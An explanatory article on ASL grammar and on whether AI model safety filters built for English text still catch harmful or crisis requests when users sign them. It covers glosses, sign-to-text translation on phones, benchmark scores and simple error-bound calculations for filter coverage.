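# Do safety filters built for English text cover requests signed in American Sign Language?

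## American Sign Language, and how a signed request reaches an assistant

American Sign Language (ASL) is a natural language of Deaf communities, mainly in the United States and Canada. Signers express it with their hands, face and upper body, and understand it by sight. AI assistants, programs that answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language, have safety checks meant to stop harmful requests and detect when a user may be in danger. Developers have built those checks mostly on written English, so it is unclear whether they still work when a user signs to a camera.

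The Pixel 11 phone, in shops by August 21, 2026, lets its owner sign in ASL wherever they would otherwise type, including in a request to Google's assistant, Gemini, and turns the signing into English text (Google DeepMind, *Putting sign language AI into users’ hands*, 2026). The user adds a sign-to-text button to the on-screen keyboard and signs to the front camera with one hand or two (Yuan, *Here's how to use sign-to-text translation on Pixel 11*, 2026). Before then, Deaf people generally had to type their requests to an assistant in English, which is a second language for many signers. Some assistants also accept video, so a user can show them signing without a translation step in between.

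A signed request is anything a user asks an assistant in ASL on camera. Coverage means how reliably the safety checks catch a harmful request in a given language and medium, compared with the same request in written English. It is separate from comprehension, which means how much of the request the assistant understands. An assistant could understand a harmful signed request well enough to answer it while a filter running alongside it fails to detect it.

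### A language separate from English

For much of the twentieth century, experts regarded signing as a visual copy of speech or a kind of pantomime rather than a language, according to *From Contact to Conversation*, a review of research on protactile, a touch-based language. Schools for deaf children favoured an "oralist" method, which taught pupils to read lips and pronounce words without signing. The National Science Foundation's *Cataloging American Sign Language* describes how views of signing began to change. William Stokoe, a scholar of Old and Middle English, joined Gallaudet College in Washington in 1955. While teaching Chaucer, he noticed that his students signed to one another despite the preference for oralism, and he became convinced that they were using a true language.

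Stokoe published *Sign Language Structure* in 1960. *William Stokoe and the discipline of sign language linguistics* calls it the first modern linguistic analysis of a signed language, but says it made little impression at first on linguists or educators. Some of the doubters were deaf. The dictionary that Stokoe and two Gallaudet colleagues published in 1965 did more to win linguists over.

Stokoe's central finding was that a sign consists of a handshape, a location on or near the body, and a movement, just as a spoken word consists of sounds that mean nothing alone. Later linguists added the direction the palm faces. Changing any one of these produces a different sign, much as changing one sound turns "mat" into "bat", the comparison that *Iconicity and Sign Lexical Acquisition* uses. Signing is not another form of English. The same review points out that ASL and British Sign Language are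 unrelated and that their users cannot understand each other, although English speakers surround both communities.

English on the hands does exist, under the name of manual codes for English. Educators invented these codes to show deaf children the structure of English sentences, and Signing Exact English, from the early 1970s, is among the best known. It borrows many signs from ASL but puts them in English order, and adds invented signs for articles, for forms of "to be" and for endings such as "-ing". The sentence "My hair is wet" takes four signs in Signing Exact English, one for each word. In ASL it takes three, MY HAIR WET, because ASL has no verb that corresponds to "is". (The capitals are glosses: English words that serve as labels for signs. A gloss is a linguist's note and does not translate the sentence.)

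The difference between ASL and a manual code for English matters a good deal for safety checks. Software that recognised each sign of a manual code could join the labels into something close to an English sentence, which an English filter could then examine. Doing the same with ASL produces a list of words that lacks much of the grammar and whose order may mislead. The boundary is blurred in practice, since many signers shift toward English-like signing when they talk to hearing people, and some may do so with a phone. But a safety check cannot rely on that shift, and a Deaf user should not have to sign in English to get the protection an English speaker gets.

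### How ASL builds a sentence

A plain ASL statement usually follows the same subject-verb-object order as English, as in DOG CHASE MY CAT. But signers often name the topic first and then comment on it. With the cat as the topic, a signer can produce MY CAT, DOG CHASE to say that the dog chased the cat, or MY CAT, CHASE DOG to say that the cat chased the dog. The signer marks MY CAT as the topic by raising the eyebrows and tilting the head back slightly while signing it, then pausing briefly. Without those cues, MY CAT, DOG CHASE becomes MY CAT DOG CHASE, and an English reader would struggle to tell who chased whom.

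In *Machine Translation for Sign Languages*, a survey written for linguists, Mercanoglu Sincan, Pelykh and colleagues (2027) find that most sign languages also have relatively flexible word order, and that a single signed phrase can correspond to several word orders in a spoken language.

ASL verbs also lack tense endings. A sign such as YESTERDAY, usually near the start, sets the time of what follows. Without such a sign, the viewer infers the time from context.

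Verbs do change form in other ways, mainly in how the hand moves. The basic sign SICK brings the middle finger to the forehead in a few repeated touches. Slow, heavy, elliptical strokes change the meaning to "sick for a long time". Tense movements with slow returns mean "getting sick over and over again", and one very fast movement into a long hold means "very sick". Someone writing glosses in a hurry would write SICK for all of these, which would hide differences that matter to an assistant that should notice when a user's condition is getting worse.

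### Grammar on the face and head

English speakers can turn a statement into a question by changing the word order or raising their pitch at the end, while ASL signers use their faces. Linguists call such signals non-manual markers, which are movements of the face, head or body that carry grammar.

The pattern is simplest in yes-or-no questions. Zhang, Shalev-Arkushin and colleagues (2025) built a system that turns English text into signed video. In *Towards AI-driven Sign Language Generation with Non-manual Markers*, they use the example "Do you commute to work by bike?" The hands produce signs that they gloss, roughly, as YOU TEND COMMUTE WORK BICYCLE, and raised eyebrows make them a question. Without the raised eyebrows, a viewer would take the same signs as a statement.

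Signers lower their eyebrows to ask questions with "what", "where" or "who", and they can leave out the question word. *A Case Study of a Deaf Autistic Adolescent’s Affective and Linguistic Expressions* gives the example MIDDLE NAME YOU, which means "What is your middle name?" when signed with a furrowed brow throughout. Signers also frown when they are angry. Grammatical expressions differ from emotional ones mainly in timing, because they start and stop with the phrase they belong to. A system that judged a user's mood from single frames could easily mistake a question for anger.

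Benitez-Quiroz, Gökgöz and colleagues (2014), in *Discriminant Features and Temporal Structure of Nonmanuals in American Sign Language*, examined how dependable these signals are in 2,347 clips of 15 Deaf native signers. One camera filmed the upper body and another filmed the face in close-up. The researchers marked by hand when the brows, mouth, teeth and head moved in each clip. They then used a computer to search for movements, and pairs of movements with a particular timing relative to each other, that distinguished one kind of sentence from the rest.

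Raised brows appeared in 92 percent of yes/no questions, and lowered brows in 89 percent of ordinary questions with a question word. When the question word came at the end of the sentence, the latter figure rose to 99 percent. So signers nearly always show on the face that they are asking a question. But raised brows are a less reliable sign that a sentence is a question, since they also appeared in 57 percent of plain assertions, probably because so many assertions open with a topic. Yes/no questions are distinguished by brows that stay raised to the end of the sentence, which a single video frame cannot show.

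Signers can negate a sentence with a headshake, which makes a separate sign for "not" optional. They turned their heads to the right in 62 percent of positive assertions and 97 percent of negative ones, but turned them right and then immediately left in only 14 percent of positive assertions, compared with 70 percent of negative ones. A brisk, continuous shake means "not", but slower or interrupted head movements may mean something else or nothing.

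Signers also use their brows to mark conditions. The sign IF is optional, and 89 percent of the conditional sentences in the recordings had raised brows. The signer raises the brows during the "if" part and normally lowers them before the consequence. In 41 percent of conditionals, Benitez-Quiroz and colleagues also saw the upper teeth touch the lower lip while the brows were up, which they attributed to signers mouthing the English word "if". ASL signers do mouth English words in this way, particularly alongside nouns.

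In a negative conditional, signers keep their brows raised while shaking their head, and neither signal interferes with the other. In questions with "who" or "what", however, the headshake doesn't clearly distinguish negative from positive, and the researchers suspect that the face cannot express both meanings without help from the hands.

These figures come from favourable conditions. The signers worked in a studio and reproduced sentences they had just watched on video, and the researchers discarded any clip whose meaning was unclear. A phone camera will capture less detail when someone signs in a dim kitchen. The rates are good evidence of where ASL expresses its grammar, but weaker evidence of what software could recover from everyday video.

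### One sentence in three versions

ASL can express "take a pill" with one verb, in which the hand moves to the mouth as if putting a pill in. Its gloss is TAKE-PILL, and the hyphen shows that it is a single sign. Using the patterns above, a user can sign three sentences about a medicine with exactly the same hand movements.

| Hands | Brows | Head | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| I TAKE-PILL | at rest | still | "I take the pills." |
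| I TAKE-PILL | raised to the end | tilted forward | "Do I take the pills?" |
| I TAKE-PILL | at rest | shaking | "I don't take the pills." |

In a fourth version, the signer raises the brows during the same two signs, then lowers them and adds a consequence, meaning "If I take the pills, I feel dizzy." A system that followed only the hands would miss the "if", which is expressed by the raised brows, and might report that the user takes the pills and feels dizzy.

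The statement in the top row is also ambiguous. Its verb has no tense, so I TAKE-PILL can mean "I take the pills", said by a patient who follows a prescription, or "I took the pills", which in some conversations is an emergency. Another person would normally know which was meant from the earlier conversation, or would ask.

Signers can make the meaning clearer by adding NOT, a sign for a completed action, or a time sign such as EVERY-DAY, and many would. The example shows how much a signer can leave out of the hand signs while the sentence remains good ASL. Its vocabulary is also ordinary, so a list of dangerous words, however long, would not distinguish these sentences from one another.

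### Space, depiction and other people's words

A signer can refer back to people in a story by giving each one a spot in space. For example, after introducing a sister, the signer points to a spot on one side, and from then on that spot stands for her. A doctor may get a spot on the other side. Signers can keep several such spots in use, though in practice no more than about eight. Pointing to a person's spot means "she" or "he", like a pronoun in written English, and the same pointing sign means "you" when it is aimed at the person being addressed.

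Many verbs move between these places. GIVE means "she gives me" when it moves from the sister's spot toward the signer, and "I give her" when the same handshape moves outward. For "ask a question", the signer bends an upright index finger toward the person asked. Bending it twice, in two directions, means asking two people, and bending it once while sweeping the hand means asking a whole group. Mercanoglu Sincan and colleagues stress that anyone recognising such signs has to work out whether a movement belongs to the sign itself or shows who did what to whom. This matters for a safety check because, in a message about threats or violence, the path of the hand may be the only thing that shows whether the user is in danger or is making the threat.

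Signers also use space in depicting signs, also called classifiers. The handshape represents a kind of thing, and the hand's position or movement shows where the thing is or how it moves. An upright index finger can represent a person on foot, and two upright fingers a pair of people. Moving the single finger toward the pair shows one person walking up to two others. A hand with the thumb and first two fingers extended represents a car or other vehicle, and lowering it onto the flat palm of the other hand shows the vehicle parking. The signer can make the car swerve, roll or stop just short of the person. No dictionary lists these combinations, because the signer composes them on the spot.

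Depicting signs make up roughly 18 percent of signs in ASL narratives, but only about one percent in casual conversation. A user asking for tomorrow's weather may never need one, but a user describing an accident, or what somebody did to them last night, is telling a story and probably will. Mercanoglu Sincan and colleagues note that across sign languages, fixed, dictionary-type signs may account for less than 60 percent of discourse, with pointing and depicting signs among the rest. They conclude that recognition systems built on a closed vocabulary are insufficient.

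Signers also use role shift to report what other people say or think. The signer turns the shoulders a little, changes the direction of gaze, takes on the other person's expression and signs as that person. Within the shift, "I" can mean the person quoted. Someone worried about a sister might sign MY SISTER, turn slightly to one side and continue I AFRAID GO HOME, meaning that the sister is afraid to go home. A system that missed the turn of the shoulders would attribute the fear to the user and offer help to the wrong person. Mistaking a user's own words for a quotation would be a worse error.

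### Spelling and variation

ASL signers fingerspell names and other words that have no established sign. The American manual alphabet has a one-handed shape for each letter of the English alphabet, and J and Z also involve a movement. Fingerspelling is the part of ASL closest to written English, and a filter could match a correctly read word against the same lists it uses for typed text. Reading the word correctly is difficult because signers spell quickly and, in relaxed conversation, form the letters less distinctly than in textbook pictures. A user who asks about a particular medicine may well spell its name, so the most important word in a request can be the one signed fastest.

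Signers in different parts of the United States also use different signs for everyday things such as birthdays. The best-documented variety is Black ASL, which developed in the segregated schools that Southern states ran for Black deaf children. Compared with white signers of the same generations, Black ASL signers use two-handed forms and a larger signing space more often, and they make some signs higher, at the forehead. These habits could put signers at a disadvantage when they hold a phone in one hand and have to keep the other within the frame.

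Mercanoglu Sincan and colleagues warn that AI systems may erase regional and minority varieties of sign language if their training recordings favour certain groups. Any single figure for how well a system reads ASL is therefore an average, and the system may read some signers much better than others.

### Where a safety check can sit

Developers guard assistants mainly with safety filters and refusal training. A safety filter is a classifier, a separate program that sorts material into categories such as "allowed" and "harmful" and can block the assistant's input or output. Refusal training changes the assistant itself. Developers show the model harmful requests paired with suitable refusals, or reward it for declining, until it turns down such requests on its own.

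This leaves three places for a check: on the input, in the model, and on the output.

An input filter examines a request before or while the model processes it. A filter built for text can examine a signed request only if another component has first turned the signing into text.

For the model itself to refuse a signed request, it has to understand enough of the request to identify what the user wants, and the refusal behavior it learned from English examples has to carry over to a request that looks nothing like them. A model might meet the first condition without the second.

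An output filter examines the assistant's answer. ASL affects this check least, because assistants usually reply in written English even when the request came in another form, and harmful instructions in English look the same whatever prompted them. But a filter that examines only the answer can miss a misunderstood request. Suppose a user signs "I took the pills" in despair, and the assistant mistakes this for a remark about a daily routine and replies with a cheerful tip about drinking enough water. Every word of that reply is harmless, so the filter would have no basis for blocking it.

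### The three forms of a signed request

A signed request reaches an assistant as glosses, translated English or raw video, and what a check can do with it depends on the form.

Glosses are a row of labels, one for each sign the software recognises. A linguist who writes glosses by hand usually draws a line above them to show where the brows rise or the head shakes. If the software omits that line, all three versions of the pill sentence come out as I TAKE-PILL. A text filter will accept the labels as input because they are English words, but they do not form an English sentence and they leave out much of what the signer expressed.

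Translated English is a full sentence, such as "Do I take the pills?" Google DeepMind designed the Pixel feature to produce sentences directly, without glosses in between. An English filter can read a translated request exactly as it would a typed one, but it depends on the translation being accurate. If the translation software fails to detect a headshake, a signed "I don't take the pills" becomes "I take the pills", and nothing in the text shows that the negation is missing.

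Raw video goes directly to a model that accepts it, without a separate translation step. The video preserves the signer's facial expressions, use of space and shoulder turns for a model that can interpret them. On this route, the request may never become text before the model answers. In that case, a text filter on the input has no text to check, so any protection has to come from a filter that can interpret video, the model's own training, or a check on the reply.

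## Safety checks that read glosses

A developer could check glosses with an existing English filter, which seems easier than building one that interprets video. But linguists devised glosses to index recordings of signing, not to replace them.

### What glosses are for

Sign languages have no written form in general use, so linguists use glosses as searchable labels to find every instance of a sign in many hours of video. In *How2Sign* (2020), a large collection of ASL videos, two plus signs mark repetition, so AGAIN++ means "again and again". The letters CL mark a depicting sign, and a note in brackets describes what it depicts, as in TODAY BIKE CL:3 (going uphill) for a bicycle climbing a hill.

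Signers generally do not read or write glosses in everyday life, according to Müller, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Considerations for meaningful sign language machine translation based on glosses*. *Findings of the Second WMT Shared Task on Sign Language Translation (WMT-SLT23)* (Müller, Alikhani and colleagues, 2023) still described the belief that glosses are a full writing system as a common misconception among machine translation researchers. Because signers rarely use glosses, they are likely to have trouble correcting a gloss-based check. A signer who reads English can spot a wrong English sentence, but may not be able to tell whether a string of glosses accurately records what they signed.

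*We do use it, but not how hearing people think* (2024), a study of Deaf and hard-of-hearing users of language models, nonetheless suggests training text-based AI on ASL gloss as a practical first step while sign recognition remains imperfect.

### From video to verdict

A gloss-based check would have two stages. A recogniser would convert the video into a sequence of glosses, and a text classifier would then use them to allow the request, block it or raise an alert. Mercanoglu Sincan and colleagues describe the same structure in early sign language translation systems, which predicted glosses and then translated them so that the second stage could use established methods for translating text.

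The first losses occur because many recognisers concentrate on the hands. Without the face, they can get even the labels wrong. *Sign Language Recognition and Translation for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) gives an example from Azerbaijani Sign Language, in which the signs for TOURIST and TRAVEL look much alike on the hands. A neural network given only the positions of points on the hands confused the two in 37 percent of test samples. Adding facial features reduced this to 11 percent.

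The recogniser also has to work out where one sign ends and the next begins. *SignGPT and the Visual Language Toolkit* (Brown, Ranum and colleagues, 2026) reports that no single cue marks these boundaries reliably and that recent systems reach up to 85 percent accuracy on certain datasets.

The recogniser then picks a label for each sign from a fixed list. Two of the larger ASL collections for training such systems, WLASL and ASL Citizen, cover 2,000 and 2,731 signs. When a user produces a sign outside the list, the recogniser must either skip it or output a wrong label. Depicting signs fall outside any list. A human annotator can add a note such as "(going uphill)", but a recogniser limited to fixed labels cannot. Recognition is hard even for signs that are on the list. *Sign Language Recognition in the Age of LLMs* (2026) found that general-purpose models that accept video often do poorly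 at naming single ASL signs.

A gloss can label every sign correctly and still omit who gives and who receives. The direction of the sign GIVE may be all that shows whether a user's sister gives pills to the user or the user gives pills to her sister. A careful annotator would record the direction, but a recogniser that outputs only dictionary labels produces MY SISTER PILL GIVE in both cases.

An English filter may then misread the glosses. Müller, Jiang and colleagues give a Swiss German Sign Language sentence whose glosses, put into English, are CHILDREN REJOICE WHY HOLIDAYS APPROACHING. The sentence means "The children are happy because the holidays are approaching," but a filter trained on English could easily mistake the glosses for a question because they contain WHY.

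A gloss can also have more than one meaning. *How Do Lexical Senses Correspond Between Spoken German and German Sign Language?* (2026) describes a sign glossed FRECH, "cheeky", whose form also has an unrelated meaning. *Gloss2Text* (2024) found that the gloss for CLOUDY had several translations, including "unstable", in a set of German weather forecasts.

*Sigma* (2025) points out that recognition errors pass into the next stage, and that developers typically train the two stages for separate tasks instead of optimising them together. Training a safety classifier on clean glosses from human annotators would not expose it to a recogniser's mistakes.

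### The smallest possible error

These losses set a minimum error for any check that receives only glosses, however good the classifier is. If two utterances with different meanings produce the same gloss string, the classifier gets the same input for both and has to treat them alike.

Let g be a gloss string and P(g) the share of all requests that produce it. "Harmful" here covers any request that should set off the filter, including a message from someone in danger. Among the requests that produce g, a share P(harmful|g) are harmful and the rest, P(harmless|g), are not. If the classifier always flags g, it is wrong about the harmless ones. If it never flags g, it is wrong about the harmful ones. The best it can do is choose whichever mistake is rarer. Adding this up over all strings gives

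error ≥ Σ P(g) × min[P(harmful|g), P(harmless|g)], where the sum runs over every string g.

Suppose the recogniser outputs I TAKE-PILL for 100 requests, and 30 of them come from users in a real crisis. A filter that never flags the string misses 30 crises, and one that always flags it raises 70 false alarms. Flagging at random half the time gives 50 errors on average. No rule based on the string alone can average fewer than 30 errors.

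The rule with the fewest errors misses every crisis in this example, so it may not be the right one. If a developer considers a missed crisis more than about 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm (70 divided by 30), the filter should flag all 100 requests.

A good overall score can also hide the problem. Adding 900 requests whose strings are never ambiguous lowers the minimum error across all 1,000 to 0.1 × 0.3, or 3 percent. A filter with the resulting 97 percent accuracy would still miss all 30 of those crises.

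A more capable language model would not remove this limit. Developers could have one rewrite the glosses as a fluent English sentence before the filter reads them, but the model would have only the glosses to work from and would have to guess whether the signer's eyebrows were raised. The sentence might even make matters worse by looking more certain than the glosses did.

Information from outside the gloss string can help, especially the earlier conversation. Müller, Jiang and colleagues think this context may be indispensable for sign languages, because signers often introduce a person once and then refer to them only by pointing. But every gloss translation system they reviewed translated one sentence at a time.

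Glosses of real ASL are often ambiguous. In *Targeted Linguistic Analysis of Sign Language Models with Minimal Translation Pairs*, Karabüklü, Misra and colleagues (2026) sorted annotated ASL recordings by how the signers had marked their grammar. Only the face or head marked the question in 93 of 150 yes/no questions, and the "if" in 50 of 205 conditionals. Bare glosses would make those 93 questions look like statements.

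However, the recordings came from only four signers, and a sentence such as "Are Jen and Joe married?" is harmless as a question or a statement. The counts show that glosses often merge different meanings, but not how often a safety decision would depend on the difference. To calculate the minimum error for real requests, researchers would need a large set of signed requests with both glosses and safety judgements.

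### The critique from translation research

Translation researchers have debated whether glosses preserve enough meaning. Müller, Jiang and colleagues reviewed 14 papers on translating to or from glosses and found that eight did not adequately discuss the limits of the approach. They conclude that gloss translation suffers from "inherent and irrecoverable information loss", because a single line of labels cannot represent what signers express simultaneously with their hands, face and use of space.

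The reviewers' second complaint is about the data. All 14 papers used PHOENIX, a set of about 8,000 sentence pairs from German television weather forecasts, and 12 dealt only with German and German Sign Language. Hearing interpreters signed the forecasts live. They sometimes left out information or followed German grammar more closely than that of the sign language, which would make the glosses look more like a spoken language than ordinary signing does. The glosses also record mostly what the hands do. The reviewers call higher translation scores on this dataset "near meaningless" scientifically. The data would be even less useful for a safety filter, because weather forecasts contain almost nothing that a filter should catch.

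The scores were also hard to compare. Most of the papers reported BLEU, a measure of how many words and short phrases a translation shares with a reference, without explaining exactly how it was calculated. Müller, Jiang and colleagues scored one gloss sequence against its reference twice, and got 25.61 when the software first split the glosses into smaller pieces and 10.18 when it did not.

Glossing conventions differ between collections, so a safety filter trained on one set of labels may misread another. Annotation is also extremely slow, which limits the amount of training material. Brown and colleagues report that only about 15 percent of the video in the British Sign Language Corpus, a major research collection, has any annotation.

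Many newer translation systems, including the one Google DeepMind built for the Pixel, skip glosses. But the critique of glosses is about translation, which has to recover a whole sentence, and a safety check can sometimes work with less than that.

### Adding the face and space back

A gloss can have more than one line. Linguists commonly add tiers, which are parallel lines of annotation for the brows, head, gaze and use of space, tied to the same moments in the video. Zhang and colleagues took a related approach in their ASL generation system, representing the manual and non-manual parts of a sentence separately.

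Software can now draft some of these tiers. Brown and colleagues are developing a toolkit for British Sign Language that estimates the 3D shape of the face, then applies rules to predict when a signer blinks, nods, or tilts or shakes their head. It also tracks gaze and eyebrow movement, and can export the results as time-aligned annotations for a linguist to review. They are still developing tools to track pointing and other uses of space. They do not report how accurate the face tools are, and they intend the toolkit for research and translation, not moderation.

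In the invented example, a tier for the brows and head would split the single string into two. Suppose 60 of the 100 requests had raised brows or a headshake, and only two of those came from users in crisis:

| What the classifier sees | Requests | Crises | Fewest possible errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| I TAKE-PILL, no tier | 100 | 30 | 30 |
| I TAKE-PILL, brows raised or head shaking | 60 | 2 | 2 |
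| I TAKE-PILL, brows at rest and head still | 40 | 28 | 12 |

With the tier, the minimum number of errors falls from 30 to 14. The best rule now flags the last group and allows the other, which misses two crises instead of 30 and raises 12 false alarms. Those 12 users might be patients describing a daily routine. The check would need a time sign, the earlier conversation or a follow-up question to tell them from users in crisis.

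An extra tier can never raise the minimum error, but a classifier benefits only if it can use the tier. In *SignAlignLM*, İnan, Sicilia and Alikhani (2025) tested language models on glosses from the same German weather forecasts. Their main text model was Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, and they scored its German translations with BLEU-1, which counts matching single words. Without further training, the model scored 24.5 when given only the glosses and an instruction. One worked example raised the score to 27.1, while a list of glossing rules lowered it to 22.8.

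The researchers also tried glosses with added tags for high or low intensity, which signers of German Sign Language show through non-manual markers. A version of the model trained on plain glosses and English tasks scored 22.7 on plain glosses, but no higher than 21.2 on tagged ones. Because it had never trained on the tags, the result does not show that enriching glosses fails, but it suggests that developers cannot expect an existing classifier, such as an English safety filter, to handle tags it was not trained on.

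In the strongest result for glosses, a text model trained on glosses scored 27.1, while a separate model trained on the videos scored 12.8. But human annotators had written the glosses, so the text model's input contained no recogniser errors. İnan and colleagues acknowledge the arguments against using glosses in translation, but reply that research on teaching supports using them as an interface for signers. They did not test ASL or safety decisions.

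A bare gloss may still be enough for a coarse alert. I TAKE-PILL shows that the subject is pills, though not whether the user is asking, denying or reporting an emergency. If the classifier only has to decide whether a request concerns medicines, nearly all requests with that string have the same correct answer, so the minimum error for the string is close to zero. The assistant could then ask what the user meant. That would be better than blocking the request, since in the invented example 70 of the 100 users have no emergency. The alert would fail if the recogniser missed the one sign that named the subject, or if the user fingerspelled the name of a medicine and the system could not read it.

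### Whether any assistant works this way

No deployed assistant is publicly known to moderate signed requests by their glosses, though a company could run such a check without announcing it. There is little published evidence on safety filters for signed input in general. In *Not What a Child Expressed*, Memon, Vo and colleagues (2026) found no publicly documented evaluation of automatic sign translation working together with the text-based systems that protect children online.

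Memon and colleagues suggest running small detectors on the user's own device for signs that matter to safety, which would be close to a coarse gloss alert. Such detectors could cover signed video that never becomes text. Similar recognition already runs on very small chips, though for another sign language and with wearable sensors instead of a camera. Memon and colleagues also plan to check whether the system's vocabulary contains the safety-critical signs, and to repeat the check as the language changes. Any gloss-based filter would need this vocabulary check before its first test.

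## Translating the signing into English first

The Pixel feature translates signing directly into English with a Google model called SL2T, short for sign-language-to-text. An English filter can be applied to the translation, but it will classify the request correctly only if the translation preserves what makes the request harmful or harmless.

### From the camera to Gemini

A user might open Gemini, switch the keyboard to sign-to-text and sign a question about taking pills with food. MediaPipe Holistic, software on the phone, finds pose landmarks in the video, which are the coordinates of points on the signer's hands, face and body. According to Google DeepMind, the phone sends only these coordinates to a Google server, so it can discard the video immediately. Before the release, Android Central's *Gboard could have a huge accessibility feature on the way* reported that Google would also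 delete the coordinates after translating them.

On the server, SL2T converts the coordinates into English and streams the text back to the phone. As with dictated speech, the user can read the text, correct it and then send it to Gemini, where an input filter can examine it.

This design protects the signer's privacy by keeping the video off the server, but it also means that the server can't run a video filter and nobody can later compare a doubtful translation with the original signing. The coordinates also leave out everything else in the picture, such as an injury or an empty medicine packet on the table, so the English text has to convey the whole message. People who type in English don't send a picture either, so signers are no worse off in this respect.

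Landmarks miss some of the signing. Tanzer (2025), in *FLEURS-ASL*, calls relying on MediaPipe-style poses "fundamentally flawed" because they leave out meaningful features such as the tongue. They also cannot represent hands with an unusual number or form of fingers. Tanzer used landmarks in a translation model anyway and later helped develop SL2T.

The user's review of the translation is the last chance to correct an error before the text reaches the filter. Users are most likely to catch a mistake when it produces strange English and when they read English comfortably, which not all Deaf people do.

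More people can now use this route. *Google expands Gboard's sign language interpreter* (Schenck, 2026) reported that on December 1, 2026, Google extended SL2T's keyboard feature, previously limited to the Pixel 11, to certain other Pixel, Samsung and Motorola phones. The phones need Android 17 and Gemini Intelligence, a set of AI features that Google has so far brought only to fairly new models.

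### What a score of 70 means

Google DeepMind trained SL2T on more than 100,000 hours of data in over 50 sign languages, and about a quarter of that was ASL. In the company's experiments, models trained on many sign languages together did better than models trained on one. The developers also worked on one-handed signing, on fairness to left-handed signers, and on stopping the model from producing text when nobody is signing. If the model invented text, a safety filter could block or report a user for words they never signed.

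SL2T scored 70 on the FLEURS-ASL benchmark, as measured by BLEURT. To build the benchmark, Tanzer had five Certified Deaf Interpreters translate English sentences from Wikipedia articles into ASL. They spent five to six hours preparing for each hour of finished video and produced 1,749 signed sentences, about seven and a half hours of video. A system being tested translates the signing back into English, and its output should match the meaning of the original sentence.

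BLEURT estimates how well it does. It is itself a language model, trained to judge how closely a translation matches a reference sentence. As *SONAR-SLT* (2025) explains, it is designed to capture meaning and fluency, while older measures mainly count shared words and phrases. A score of 70 doesn't mean that 70 percent of the sentences were correct. Other results on the benchmark give a better idea of the scale:

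| Translator | BLEURT | Test material |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, two general-purpose models from 2024 | about 32 | 40 sampled sentences |
| Tanzer's model, not trained on the benchmark | 37.2 | zero-shot test set |
| Tanzer's model, given earlier text and trained further on the same interpreters | 43.4 | signer-dependent test set |
| A Deaf native signer | 64.6 | 40 sampled sentences |
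| SL2T, not trained on the benchmark | 70 | signer-dependent test set |

The general-purpose models showed virtually no understanding of ASL and still scored about 32, so only a score well above that is evidence of comprehension. By December 2025, *Lost in Translation, Found in Embeddings* (2025) had reported a model that beat Tanzer's on the benchmark without training on it. SL2T's score is still far above Tanzer's results, and differences between the test sets alone are unlikely to explain a gap that large.

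The comparison with the Deaf signer is much weaker. One person with professional experience in sign language education translated 40 sentences, eight from each interpreter, seeing each sentence in isolation before seeing the rest of the article. Tanzer warns that the human scores are "not perfectly comparable" because the sample is small and may not be representative.

The scoring method also puts the annotator at a disadvantage. An interpreter may reasonably change the wording when putting an English sentence into ASL, so a faithful translation of the ASL can differ from the original English. Tanzer found that the human translations looked good despite their modest scores. A machine may have an advantage, since the Wikipedia sentences are public and could have been in its training data. SL2T's lead of 5.4 points is therefore poor evidence that it understands ASL better than a Deaf signer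 does.

For safety, it matters even more that the benchmark's sentences are mostly in the third person and include no dialogue. Messages to an assistant are full of "I" and "you", and those words can distinguish a user who is describing a danger from one who is posing it. The interpreters were also recorded professionally against clean backgrounds. Google DeepMind acknowledges that benchmark results alone don't guarantee a system will work in practice, but its announcement gives no separate score for one-handed signing on a phone.

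### How one error can change a verdict

Google DeepMind published five of the benchmark's sentences beside SL2T's translations and pointed out the mistakes. Two sentences, one about the Cook Islands and one about income tax in federal countries, came through almost intact. The tax sentence lost only the word "can", so rates that "can vary" between regions simply vary in the translation.

The worst result was for a sentence about a feathered, warm-blooded bird of prey that walked upright and had claws like a velociraptor's. SL2T misread one fingerspelled letter and wrote that the creature "eats grey". It also missed the depicting sign for the claws and said that the animal walked like a velociraptor.

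In a sentence about a rugby tournament, SL2T produced "start" instead of "kicked off". ASL verbs have no tense, and SL2T had little context in an isolated sentence to indicate when the event happened. Google DeepMind also lists rare signs and passive constructions among the remaining problems.

A sentence about great-grandchildren standing on an alien world ended with a question mark in the original and a full stop in the translation. It was more a musing than a direct question, so the interpreter may not have signed it as a question.

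These mistakes do little harm in an encyclopedia article, but similar ones could change how a filter treats a request. The following examples are invented:

| Error | What the user signs | What the filter reads | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread fingerspelling | "I'm meeting Bob at the airport." | "I'm meeting bomb at the airport." | Blocks a harmless message |
| Misread number | "I've taken six of them." | "I've taken two of them." | Misses a possible overdose |
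| Wrong tense | "I wanted to die," about last year | "I want to die." | Treats a past crisis as a present one |
| Wrong tense | "I took all the pills." | "I take all the pills." | Misses an emergency |
| Missing depicting sign | "He came at me with his fist raised." | "He came to me." | Misses a threat |
| Missing depicting sign | "The car came at me and stopped just short." | "The car came at me." | Raises a false alarm |

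The number in the table resembles a mistake by the annotator in Tanzer's human test, who read "6,500" as "2,500". The interpreter's hand was at an angle, so one raised finger lined up behind another, and only a close look would show that there were more than two.

A garbled translation can be safer than a fluent one with the wrong meaning, because the error is easier to spot. A user who reads English will probably notice "eats grey" and correct it, and an assistant might ask what it means. Nobody would question "I've taken two of them", because it is a normal English sentence. As translation models become more fluent, their remaining errors will probably become harder to detect.

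Including the earlier conversation could prevent some of these errors. Without any training on the benchmark, Tanzer's model improved from 37.2 to 38.3 BLEURT when given extra context. The average gain is small, but a sentence that depends on context for its tense could benefit much more.

### How translation lowers coverage

The loss can be written as a short formula. Let r be the share of harmful typed requests that a filter catches. Let k be the share of harmful signed requests whose translation keeps the decisive part. When the translation loses that part, the filter may still catch the request for some other reason, at a lower rate m. The share of harmful signed requests that it catches is then

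k × r + (1 − k) × m.

Suppose the filter catches 95 percent of harmful requests typed in English and does equally well on accurate translations of signed ones. If 90 percent of harmful signed requests are translated accurately, and the filter catches 20 percent of the rest, it catches 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 87.5 percent, of all harmful signed requests. Translation errors account for the entire drop of 7.5 percentage points.

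A better English filter would not close this gap. If the developer raised the catch rate for typed requests to 99 percent and nothing else changed, the rate for signed requests would rise to 91.1 percent, and the gap would widen slightly, from 7.5 to 7.9 percentage points. Closing it would take a translation that preserves more of the decisive details, or a check that detects when those details are missing.

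The same reasoning applies to false alarms. Suppose the filter wrongly flags 2 percent of harmless typed requests. If a tenth of harmless signed requests lose or change an important detail, and the filter flags 10 percent of those and 2 percent of the rest, its false-alarm rate for signing is 2.8 percent. Signers would then have harmless requests blocked 40 percent more often than people who type.

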